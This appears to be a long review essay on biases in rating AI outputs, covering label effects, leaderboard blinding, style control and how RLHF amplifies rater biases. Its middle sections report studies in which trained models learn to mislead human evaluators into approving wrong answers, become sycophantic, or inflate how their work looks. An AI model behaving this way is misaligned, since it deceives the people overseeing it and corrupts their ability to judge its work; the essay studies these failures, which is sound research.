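One of the styles had a rule that readers could check, which was to avoid the letter "e". Queneau's passage, as translated, follows the rule, while GPT-4's attempt uses the letter nine times. Among participants who saw the correct labels, 12 of 31 chose GPT-4's passage. When it appeared under Queneau's name, only 6 of 33 did. The groups are small, so this reversal could be chance, but there is no sign that readers overlooked a visible failure because of a famous name. Some may even have judged the passage more harshly because they expected better from Queneau, like the players disappointed by a well-reviewed game.

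### When readers prefer the AI's text under any label

Labels had much less influence in an experiment on relationship advice. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half by people and half by GPT-4. They randomly split participants into three groups and told one that people had written the advice, another that an AI had generated it, and the third nothing about the author. Each participant read five pieces and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would be satisfied with such advice.

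| Actual author | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice under every label, by an average of 0.44 points across the labels. It also scored higher when labelled as AI than the human advice did when labelled as human. Advice labelled as AI scored about 0.17 points lower than advice labelled as human, but the differences between labels did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

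The researchers mentioned the supposed author three times, but 288 of the 931 participants could not correctly recall their instructions at the end, and the researchers excluded them. Excluding inattentive people should make the effect of a label easier to see, so inattention probably isn't why the effect was small. But if the three groups were about the same size at the start, the researchers excluded around half of the people who saw no label, 30% of those who saw the human label and 14% of those who saw the AI label. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than the label they saw.

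The choice of texts may also have weakened the label's effect. Festor and colleagues took the advice from an earlier project in which people and GPT-4 wrote advice meant to sound human, and chose the pieces that readers had found most human. Some participants may not have believed that an AI wrote it. In a second experiment with 500 people, which dropped the unlabeled condition, participants again rated the AI's advice higher, and there was again little evidence that the AI label lowered ratings.

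The effect of a label may be larger when people receive the advice themselves. Festor and colleagues cite work by Rubin and colleagues, who had people describe their own emotional experience and then wait for a reply. Those who believed the reply came from an AI found it less empathic. Someone who has shared something painful may care whether a person read it, whereas Festor and colleagues' readers were judging advice about a hypothetical friend.

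An experiment with ordinary questions gave a result closer to that of the advice experiment. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025), 846 people chose between human and language-model answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. About half could see which answer came from a person and which from an AI. Both groups preferred the AI's answers, though the preference was weaker among those who saw the source. Seeing the source raised the chance of choosing the human answer by less than three percentage points (estimated coefficient 0.109).

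Even that small effect is uncertain. The researchers calculated their margin of error by grouping participants by gender, which gives too few groups for a reliable estimate. The AI's answers were also longer on average, so people may have preferred them partly for their length. Still, the experiment suggests that people who want a question answered don't necessarily think much less of an answer when they learn that an AI wrote it.

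### Readers who guess the author

Readers who see no label may still form a belief about who wrote a text. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, showed 126 Czech speakers poems by Czech poets and by GPT-4.5. Participants guessed the author correctly 45.8% of the time, slightly below chance. They gave lower ratings to poems they believed an AI had written, although the AI's poems were rated at least as highly overall.

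This does not show that the belief lowered the ratings, because a reader who dislikes a poem may infer that a machine wrote it. Chen and colleagues found the same connection among 9,152 people who took an online test with 50 pictures, about half of them made by AI. People were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how human it looked to everyone else and how often that person answered "human".

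Those people named their favourite after guessing who had made each picture. In the poetry experiment, readers in the group without labels rated each poem before guessing, and their ratings were still linked to their guesses. Poems that a reader thought were by a human scored 0.89 points higher than those the same reader thought were by an AI, about the same as the 0.81-point effect of the labels. The similar size is consistent with guesses affecting enjoyment, as labels do, but also with enjoyment affecting guesses. Only the labels give clear evidence of cause, because they were randomly assigned.

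### Why the two kinds of label can have opposite effects

A capability label usually raises expectations of skill, but a label that identifies the maker as an AI can lower a rating even if the reader thinks the AI is highly skilled. According to research reviewed by Chen and colleagues, people value the effort behind a work, its connection to a particular maker, and the feelings and intentions they attribute to a human mind. Someone may believe that a program writes flawless sonnets and still care less for them because nobody meant the words.

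This would explain why the term "AI" helped in one kind of experiment and hurt in another. Kloft and colleagues' participants expected an AI to help them identify letters even after reading that it was unreliable. Haverals and Martin's participants were less likely to choose a literary passage if it carried an AI label. People expect speed and accuracy from a machine, but readers of a literary passage tend to think about its author. Advice and factual answers fall in between, which may be why the labels had little effect on them. But these experiments also differed in their texts, questions and participants, so the explanation remains a guess.

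A label such as "written by the newest version of ChatGPT" both identifies the maker as an AI and presents that AI as advanced. Whether the label raises or lowers a rating could depend on the task, the rater's opinion of AI, and what the output is compared with.

If voters in an arena know that every contestant is an AI, their dislike of AI writing lowers their opinion of both answers by about the same amount and cancels out. Capability labels can still bias the vote, because voters may regard one model as more advanced than the other. Labels that say whether a person or an AI made the output matter more when raters compare AI outputs with human work or score one output at a time.

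### The missing test of named models

None of these experiments showed people the same answer under the names of two AI models with different reputations, one strong and one weak. Ma and colleagues labelled chatbots only as "old" and "new", and Vafa and colleagues deliberately left models unnamed. Haverals and Martin named GPT-4 in their labels, but always paired it with Queneau, so their result cannot show whether people would have favoured GPT-4 over a less famous model, or a newer model over GPT-4.

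AI judges are a poor substitute for this missing evidence. Haverals and Martin ran their first experiment on 13 language models as well as on people. The models chose GPT-4's passages 29.8% of the time under correct labels and 64.1% of the time under swapped labels. This 34.3-percentage-point change is 2.5 times as large as the change for people. The models still favoured human work when the researchers changed the labels to "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", so praising the AI's ability did not remove their bias. Nobody tested those labels on people.

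Dividing the models' bias by 2.5 would not correct for this, because the labels also affected people and models differently depending on the passage. For the passage in Cockney, a London dialect, swapping the labels made models choose GPT-4's version 67 percentage points more often, and people 12 points more often. For the passage that was supposed to avoid the letter "e", people chose GPT-4's faulty version less often when it carried Queneau's name, while the models' rate of choosing it rose from 29% to 64%. One model wrongly praised it for leaving out the letter.

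## What training does with a rating bias

Training on biased ratings changes the models themselves, while a leaderboard based on the same ratings only puts existing models in the wrong order. Even a bias that decides few votes can affect most of what a model writes after training.

### A worked example

Suppose raters score outputs by this rule:

rating = quality + *w* × impressiveness

Suppose an output's rating is its quality plus *w* times its impressiveness, where *w* is the weight raters give to impressiveness. Output A has a quality of 6 and an impressiveness of 2, while output B scores 5 on both. Their ratings are 6 + 2*w* and 5 + 5*w*, so B is rated higher when *w* exceeds one third. At a weight of exactly one third, three extra units of impressiveness make up for the loss of one unit of quality.

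To analyse what a model learns from biased ratings, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use an idealised form of RLHF. Developers reward the model for high scores and penalise it for straying from its original behaviour. The best compromise is

share of an output after training ∝ share before training × exp(β × reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is larger when developers give more weight to the reward and less to the penalty. The table applies this formula to A and B. It assumes that the model starts by producing each of them half the time, that raters choose between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reward model learns the ratings perfectly, and that β is 10.

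| Weight *w* | Rating of A | Rating of B | Raters choosing B | Model producing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 48% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 62% | 99% |

When the weight rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the raters' choices hardly change, but the model goes from producing the worse output about a quarter of the time to producing it most of the time. With β at 1, the model would produce B exactly as often as raters chose it. Stronger training exaggerates any preference the raters have, whether for quality or for displays of skill.

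### Which features training amplifies

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief, but their main theorem applies to any feature of an answer, including how impressive it looks. Training makes a feature more common if, among the answers the untrained model would give, those with the feature have a higher average value of exp(β × reward) than those without it. When training is light, only the average rewards matter:

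change in the feature's share ≈ β × *p* × (1 − *p*) × gap

Here *p* is the share of answers that had the feature before training, and the gap is the difference in average reward between answers with and without it. For a given gap, a feature found in half of the answers at first spreads about 25 times as fast as one found in 1%. Light training therefore mainly strengthens habits the model already has.

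Under heavier training, a style's highest-rated answers matter more than its average rating. Suppose half of a model's answers are plain and all get a reward of 1. The other half are showy, and 95% of those get 0.8 while the other 5% get 3. Showy answers average only 0.91, so a developer who checked only the averages would conclude that raters disliked showiness. Light training does make showy answers slightly rarer. But with β at 5, the formula makes more than 99% of answers showy, because it gives so much weight to the few with a reward of 3.

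In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and predicted whether a model would become more sycophantic. They did not test impressiveness.

The bias also does more harm when the model has little room to improve. Suppose a developer generates many answers to a request and keeps the highest-rated one, quality and impressiveness vary independently along bell curves, and *w* is one third. If quality and impressiveness vary equally widely, the developer still gets about 95% of the improvement in quality that unbiased ratings would have given. But if the task is so hard that quality varies only a tenth as much as impressiveness, the developer gets 29% of the possible improvement in quality and 96% of the possible improvement in impressiveness. Training on answers selected this way could teach the model almost entirely to be more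 impressive.

### Raters with a few minutes to judge

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on how such training affects people's judgement. The experiment used two tasks with known correct results. In one, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test in a prepared set.

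The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One predicted whether people would judge an answer and its argument correct, and the other learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. This imitated the quick checks people made in a pilot study. The substitute reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

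To judge the outputs, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering or computer science students who knew the programming language. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training. An output counted as approved if the evaluator gave it a more than 50% chance of being correct.

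Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The table shows evaluators' errors before and after training. False approval is the share of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only problems the model got wrong both times.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, predicted verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
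| Questions, Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first set-up, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so the errors did not come from losing interest. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, which rules out a few gullible people as the cause.

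Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the original 250 problems in each task. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false approval increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards, so the training method alone did not cause the larger increase. But on the reading task, the model had no incentive to argue well, and its weak arguments left many evaluators unsure. The researchers counted "unsure" as disapproval, so the lower false approval on that task does not mean people became better judges.

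The evaluators judged only whether outputs were correct, not how skilled the model seemed. The experiment is therefore more directly about persuasiveness than impressiveness, as is Palod and colleagues' study of one-sided explanations.

### A dispute over missing text

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned how realistic the training was. They examined the code and found that neither model in the reading task had the information it needed. The reward models scored an answer and its argument without the passage, so they could not check either against it. The language model saw only the first 500 or so tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged the shortened one insufficient to answer the question in more than 86% of cases. In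 the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

This resembles the hard task in the example above. A model that cannot find the right answer can still learn to argue more persuasively for a wrong one, and a reward model without the passage cannot penalise this. However, Wen and colleagues' comparison run raised correctness. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model must still have been able to learn to answer more correctly from them.

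Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original version, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Their results do not quite support their summary, which blames the missing text entirely for the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The missing text explains why the model could not improve much, but the new model or the new instructions must have helped to prevent the decline.

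In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. They also say that developers with limited computing power commonly shorten inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither the withheld passage nor the shortened inputs, and presents its training as standard. The setup affects how far the result extends, because a company training a model to answer questions about documents would normally give it the documents.

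People accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they had the full passage and were trying to be accurate. The critique does not overturn this result, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three set-ups. The original experiment shows what can happen when the reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where Chandna and colleagues expect the effect to be much smaller.

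Other evidence that training on ratings makes answers more convincing than they should be is also incomplete. Hosking and colleagues found only preliminary evidence that it makes models more assertive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares one model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On a benchmark about shopping advice, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language also became more common. This shows that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but not that evaluators were more satisfied because the language was misleading.

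### Raters who see only part of the work

Training on ratings can go wrong even if raters reason sensibly and are not biased towards impressive outputs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when a rater sees only part of what a system does. Someone who asks a chatbot to research a question, for example, usually sees its answer but not the web pages it read. The rater has to estimate the value of the whole from the visible part, and RLHF then trains the system to maximise that estimate instead of the true value.

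Lang and colleagues define two errors that the rater can make:

overestimate = max(0, estimated value − true value)

underestimate = max(0, true value − estimated value)

They average each error over everything the system does, then compare the behaviour that earns the highest ratings with the behaviour that is truly best. The trained system shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the best behaviour, the rater overestimates it more on average and gives it a higher value. It shows *overjustification* if, compared with the best behaviour, the rater underestimates it less on average and its true value is lower. In the first case, the system gains approval by looking better than it is. In the second, it gives up some performance to avoid looking worse than it is. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

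Here is an example of each, with invented numbers:

| Behaviour | True value | Rater's estimate | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best behaviour, first system | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive inflation | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Best behaviour, second system | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Overjustification | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The first system can raise its rating from 8 to 9 by doing worse work that looks better. The second does excellent work that the rater cannot fully appreciate. It raises its rating from 5 to 7 by spending some effort on making its work visible, but this lowers the true value from 8 to 7. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser on the details of last week's work. The adviser learns more about what the student has done, but the hour is less useful because it leaves no time to plan the next steps.

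Their central theorem is that if ratings favour a behaviour that is not truly best, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason follows from the definitions:

average estimate = average true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The rater's average estimate is higher for the favoured behaviour than for the best one, although its average true value is lower. On average, the rater must therefore overestimate the favoured behaviour more than the best one, or underestimate it less. The proof assumes that the same behaviour always looks the same to the rater and that developers can collect unlimited comparisons. It also covers training methods that use the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

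More suspicious raters do not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a hidden step is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and displaying a success reduces that value by 2. A rater who sees nothing about the step believes it succeeded with probability *p*, and so estimates its value at 10*p*. If the rater is suspicious enough that *p* is below 0.8, the system is rated higher for displaying its success than for succeeding quietly, although quiet success is worth more. If *p* is above 0.8, the system is rated higher for saying nothing, but a silent failure gets the same rating as a silent success, so the system is not rewarded for doing the step well.

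Developers might do better if training accounted for what raters could see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while the adjusted version found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. The adjusted method needs an exact description of what the rater believes about the unseen part, which no developer would have for real raters. However, the researchers prove that in some cases a small mistake in the description causes only a small error in what the system learns.

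Overjustification is probably this theory's closest match to impressiveness, because the system spends effort on appearing capable. But the theory's rater values the display only as information about the hidden work. Someone who simply enjoyed displays of skill would reward them even after seeing all of that work.

### Attractive faces in generated images

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) examined whether people rate a generated image more highly because the face in it is attractive, and followed that bias through human choices, leaderboards, reward models and trained systems. Attractiveness is only an analogue of technical skill, since a beautiful face does not show that the system which generated it is any good, but the bias could be a halo effect in both cases.

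The researchers analysed answers from 47 people, who each ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. They told everyone that AI had generated all the images, but half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated how attractive they found each face. The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, so that flaws in the generated images could not explain the result.

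Participants tended to rank a photograph higher if they found its face more attractive, both when judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when judging aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The tendency was weaker for fidelity (p = 0.028 for the difference). The fidelity result is still the better evidence of bias, because the aesthetic instruction asked raters what they liked, and preferring attractive faces is hardly a mistake there. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have called a face attractive partly because they had already ranked it first.

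Mannering and colleagues used such choices to simulate contests between real and generated images and see how a leaderboard could be affected. When they selected attractive generated faces and less attractive real ones, the generated images led by 124 leaderboard points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of contests. When they reversed the selection, the real images led by only 12 points. The difference in attractiveness was also smaller in the second contest (10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 34), so the two leads do not measure the advantage of being real. The researchers describe the simulation as a demonstration of what could go wrong, not an estimate of how distorted actual leaderboards are.

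Asking people about fidelity instead of aesthetics helped only a little here. In the first contest, the generated images led by 117 points among people asked about fidelity and by 131 among those asked about aesthetics.

Mannering and colleagues then tested five reward models that others had trained on human preferences between images. They used software to strengthen or weaken 40 facial features, one at a time, in 100 photographs. For four of the five models, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other feature, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest features for either of two comparison models that the researchers classify as not trained on human preferences. The software may have changed other things in the pictures along with attractiveness, but one reward model also gave higher scores to attractive faces in unedited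 photographs (correlation 0.35).

The fifth reward model, ImageReward, had a correlation of only 0.30. Its developers asked raters to consider fidelity, harmlessness and how well the image matched the request, and emphasized personal taste less than the other models' developers did. This agrees with the ranking experiment, but the reward models also differed in their images, raters and design, so the wording of the instructions may not explain the lower correlation.

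The researchers used two of the biased reward models to train image generators. With each round of training, the generated faces became more attractive, as measured by a separate model that predicts people's attractiveness ratings. They also became younger and more often female.

The clearest loss of quality came when the researchers requested "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the generation process to raise the reward model's score. For one generator, the average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward rose from 0.284 to 0.348. The reward model scored the images higher as they moved further from the request, much as biased raters prefer output B to output A. The attractiveness predictor is 81% accurate when it sorts faces into attractive and unattractive, but a change this large is unlikely to be measurement error.

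These results show that the same preference appears at each stage, and that optimising for a biased reward can strengthen it. They do not trace one group's bias into a trained system, because the reward models had learned from other people's choices, not those of the 47 participants.

Mannering and colleagues also partly removed the bias from the reward models by adjusting each score for the face's predicted attractiveness. In one case, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09. A similar correction for impressiveness would need a measure of how skilled an output looks that does not also capture how good it is.

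## Rating protocols that separate impressiveness from quality

Researchers can try to keep impressiveness out of the ratings a reward model learns from, instead of correcting the model afterwards. They can hide cues from raters, ask about different properties separately, or estimate how much a cue affects votes and subtract that effect from the ranking.

### Hiding the maker's name

Blinding keeps the maker's reputation out of a vote only if raters don't learn the model's name until they have voted. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still reveals the names after each vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the rankings. Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them, but those votes don't count.

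The timing of the reveal needs more care when several people judge the same pair. When Arena ran its video rankings on the chat service Discord, it showed the models' names after two people had voted on a pair and, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, ignored any later votes. Companies also test unreleased models on the site. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each of these models gets its own anonymous label, so visitors may not know whose model they chose even after voting.

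Visitors can defeat the blinding by asking a model who made it. Arena uses a language model to find questions such as "What is your name?" and removes those conversations, which accounted for less than 4% of votes in July 2025. But visitors may also recognise a model by its writing style, which regular visitors can learn because Arena shows the models' names after every vote.

Users should recognize a model more easily when a comparison interrupts their conversation with it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a ranking that the company, which supplies training data, runs inside its own chat application. While a user is talking to a model of their choice, the application sometimes offers a comparison between an answer from that model and one from a rival, without naming either. After the user chooses, the application reveals the names and suggests switching to the winner.

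The user already knows how one of the two models writes, so a change of tone may reveal which response came from the other model. Scale AI adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula to account for which model was already in use. This can remove the average advantage or disadvantage of being that model, but it does not make the comparison blind.

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into contests between two randomly chosen models. Models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier answers did better than expected. Visitors may have recognised the company's style, or they may have liked it, which could be why they had chosen its model. A model may also continue a conversation more smoothly when a closely related model wrote the earlier part. Answers shown on the left also had an advantage, and Arena now adjusts for both effects.

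Even perfect blinding to model identity leaves the wording, layout and delivery of answers visible. Visitors to Compar:IA penalised replayed answers without knowing which models had written them. Evaluators can hide some of these cues, but not the wording, which raters must read to judge an answer. SciArena, for example, removes bold type and bullet points, and a site could wait until both answers were complete before displaying either.

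### Scoring properties separately

Another approach is to ask raters for separate scores, such as one for accuracy and one for style. Impressed raters can then express their admiration in the style score without raising the accuracy score. Creativity researchers have long used a version of this, Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique, in which judges rate technical quality separately from creativity.

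Separate scales help only if raters can judge each property independently. Wu and Aji's crowd workers became no better at penalising errors when they scored accuracy separately. In Mannering and colleagues' study, asking about fidelity instead of aesthetics weakened the influence of attractive faces but did not remove it. A correctness scale is also of little use if raters can't check the answer, for instance by running a program before they score it.

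Rating each property on a separate scale does not remove a halo effect, because the effect pushes all the scores in the same direction. Suppose an answer deserves 3 for accuracy, 4 for completeness and 5 for clarity, and a good general impression adds 1 to each score. The average rises from 4 to 5. Adding more scales would help if the errors were independent, since many of them would cancel out, but errors from a halo effect do not.

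Nisbett and Wilson warned that a high correlation between scores is not enough to show a halo effect, because the properties being scored may themselves be correlated. To detect one, researchers first have to remove the part of the correlation that real ability explains.

### Measuring the halo that remains

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied a standard method from educational testing to language models that mark essays, with trained human markers as a comparison. The method begins with a statistical model, called many-facet Rasch measurement, that estimates the quality of each essay, the severity of each marker and the difficulty of each criterion. From these it calculates the score that a given marker should award a given essay on a given criterion. The difference between the actual and expected scores is the residual:

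residual = (actual score − expected score) / expected spread of scores

The next step is to correlate a marker's residuals for each pair of criteria across all the essays. If essays that get surprisingly high marks for grammar also tend to get surprisingly high marks for argument, the correlation is positive. Residual halo is the average of these correlations, of which there are ten if there are five criteria.

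The size of the result depends heavily on the calibration, meaning the set of scores that researchers use to estimate each essay's quality. Sunkavalli calculated residual halo for the same trained markers twice, once using only the human scores and once using the human and language-model scores together. The two sets of English essays came from a public collection:

| Markers | Scores used for calibration | First set of essays | Second set of essays |
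|---|---|---|---|
| People | Human only | 0.00–0.07 | 0.26 |
| People | Human and model | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |
| Language models | Human and model | 0.07–0.36 | 0.27–0.58 |

As a simplified example, suppose two people and eleven language models usually agree, but both people give one essay 5 on every criterion and all the models give it 3. If only the human scores count, the essay's estimated quality is 5 and the residuals are zero. If all thirteen markers count equally, the estimate falls to about 3.3, and both people's scores are about 1.7 points above it on every criterion. Several essays like this would produce a large residual halo in the second calculation, even though the people's scores are the same in both.

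The larger figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because if the essay really deserved a 5, the "halo" is merit that the models missed. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether people or models show more halo, and warns against comparing figures from studies with different calibrations. He ran the joint calibration only after seeing the first results, which had suggested that models show more halo than people. In the joint calibration, one of the two human markers showed at least as much halo as any model.

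A more serious limitation for research on impressiveness is that residual halo cannot detect a bias all markers share, because it measures only impressions that differ between them. In the same example, if a confident tone impresses every marker equally, it raises the essay's estimated quality along with all its scores, and the residuals stay at zero. Many raters may well respond to the same confident tone or tidy layout, so low residual halo does not show that scores are free of bias.

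Sunkavalli reduced the halo in language models by asking for each score in a separate request, so the model could not see its earlier scores. The median halo across six inexpensive models fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six showed a reduction. Human raters remember the scores they have just given, so the closest equivalent would be to assign each criterion to a different rater. This would stop one person's overall opinion from affecting every score, but each rater would still see the whole answer and could be impressed by it.

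### Shared standards and personal taste

People may disagree about creative work because their tastes differ, even when nobody has made a mistake. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) tried to separate differences in taste from shared professional standards. They recruited 28 freelance designers, video editors and other creative professionals to judge AI-generated advertising images, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop applications. Four models competed in each field, under codenames and in random positions.

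For each request, the professionals first chose between every pair of outputs. They then rated each output from 1 to 5 on three axes, with a separate screen for each:

- **Prompt adherence:** how faithfully it follows the request.
- **Usability:** how well it would work in its professional setting.
- **Visual appeal:** how interesting, cohesive and polished it looks.

The raters agreed more about prompt adherence than about visual appeal. Agreement was high when they could point to a plain failure, such as illegible text or a layout that emphasized the wrong thing. Once outputs were technically competent, rankings depended more on individual taste. One brand designer thought all four images for a project were usable but preferred some for their "sense of life".

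The raters scored the three criteria at least partly separately. In the final stage of work on advertising images, Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3 Image scored almost equally for prompt adherence (4.00 and 4.03), but Seedream scored much higher for visual appeal (3.90 and 2.97). There could still be some halo effect, because the professionals had already picked their favourites when they began scoring and may have raised a favourite's marks on every criterion. In the middle stage, prompt adherence and usability had a correlation of 0.65. This could also be a halo effect, but an image that ignores the request is less useful anyway.

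Agreement changed as the work progressed from first ideas to final corrections. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which is 0 when raters' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical:

| Type of work | First ideas | Mock-up | Final corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Web landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

For advertising images, attention shifted towards details that people could check. Typography came up in 3% of comments at the start and about 34% at the end. For landing pages, people increasingly explained their choices by personal preference instead. By the last stage, all four models made pages that worked, with average scores between 3.9 and 4.4 on every axis.

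These figures are rough because only about five people judged each type of work. Five people ranking outputs at random would produce an average W of 0.2, so 0.293 is not far above chance. The idea of a threshold also rests largely on written comments, which may not reveal what swayed the raters. Still, it suggests that looks could matter more in preference votes as models improve, because fewer comparisons will include a broken page that most people would reject, and polish can decide the vote when both pages work.

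This is not necessarily a bias. An advertisement is supposed to be attractive, so visual appeal is part of its quality. With separate scores, a client who cares about accuracy can ignore visual appeal, which a single vote does not allow. But the benchmark has no question about how skilled the maker seemed, so it cannot separate admiration for skill from enjoyment of the result.

### Style control and sentiment control

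Statistical adjustment changes the ranking without changing the votes. *Does style matter?* (Li and colleagues, 2024), published by LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control to the site. It added four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, each a coefficient multiplied by the normalised difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold type or lists. The adjusted ranking uses only the models' strengths, so it predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

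Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. The choice of features also made a large difference to some models' ranks:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
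| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its rank when the researchers adjusted for both length and formatting, but rose when they adjusted only for length and fell when they adjusted only for formatting. The effect of style on a model's rank therefore depends on what counts as style and on how the other models write.

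The result also depends on how analysts measure differences in style. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. AlpacaEval, an automatic test of language models, uses a curve that levels off, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. Scale AI uses the plain difference in tokens. Each measure rests on an assumption about how readers perceive length.

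*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added emotional tone and the number of emoji. A language model classified the tone of each chatbot's replies into five categories, from very negative to very positive, without considering what the user had written. Very positive replies had a coefficient of 0.0285 and neutral ones −0.0258, while the coefficient for emoji was close to zero (−0.0039). The coefficient for length was 0.238. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

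The effect of tone looks larger in the raw votes, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But that figure is not adjusted for model, length or formatting. If a strong model happened to be cheerful, its wins would make cheerfulness look more persuasive than it is.

The length adjustment has a coefficient of 0.238. If models A and B are equally strong and A's answer leads by one unit of the length measure, A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.238)), or about 56%. That advantage equals about 41 points on the usual leaderboard scale.

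Suppose A's answers always have this one-unit lead, and A wins 60% of its contests with B. Without an adjustment, A would be about 70 points ahead. Style control attributes 41 of those points to length and leaves A about 29 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 54% of contests between answers of equal length.

Arena still uses style control, which it cites in its FAQ as a reason for choosing the Bradley-Terry model, and its published ranking software includes the extra terms. The exception is the search leaderboard, where the company noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects and made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default while it investigated. Chen and colleagues had planned to add sentiment control to every category, but the changelog, which starts in July 2025, has no mention of it.

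Arena has also started ranking models on evidence other than votes. Since June 2026, it has ranked AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, partly by what people do during a session, such as downloading a file, expressing disapproval or trying again. These actions are harder to explain as a passing preference for nice formatting. But they can still reflect a first impression, because someone may download a file that looks good and discover its faults later.

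### Adjusting for loading time

Scale AI's ranking adjusts for the number of tokens, the number of formatting elements and the time each answer took to load. In the raw votes, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer answers with more formatting and, more surprisingly, those that took longer to load.

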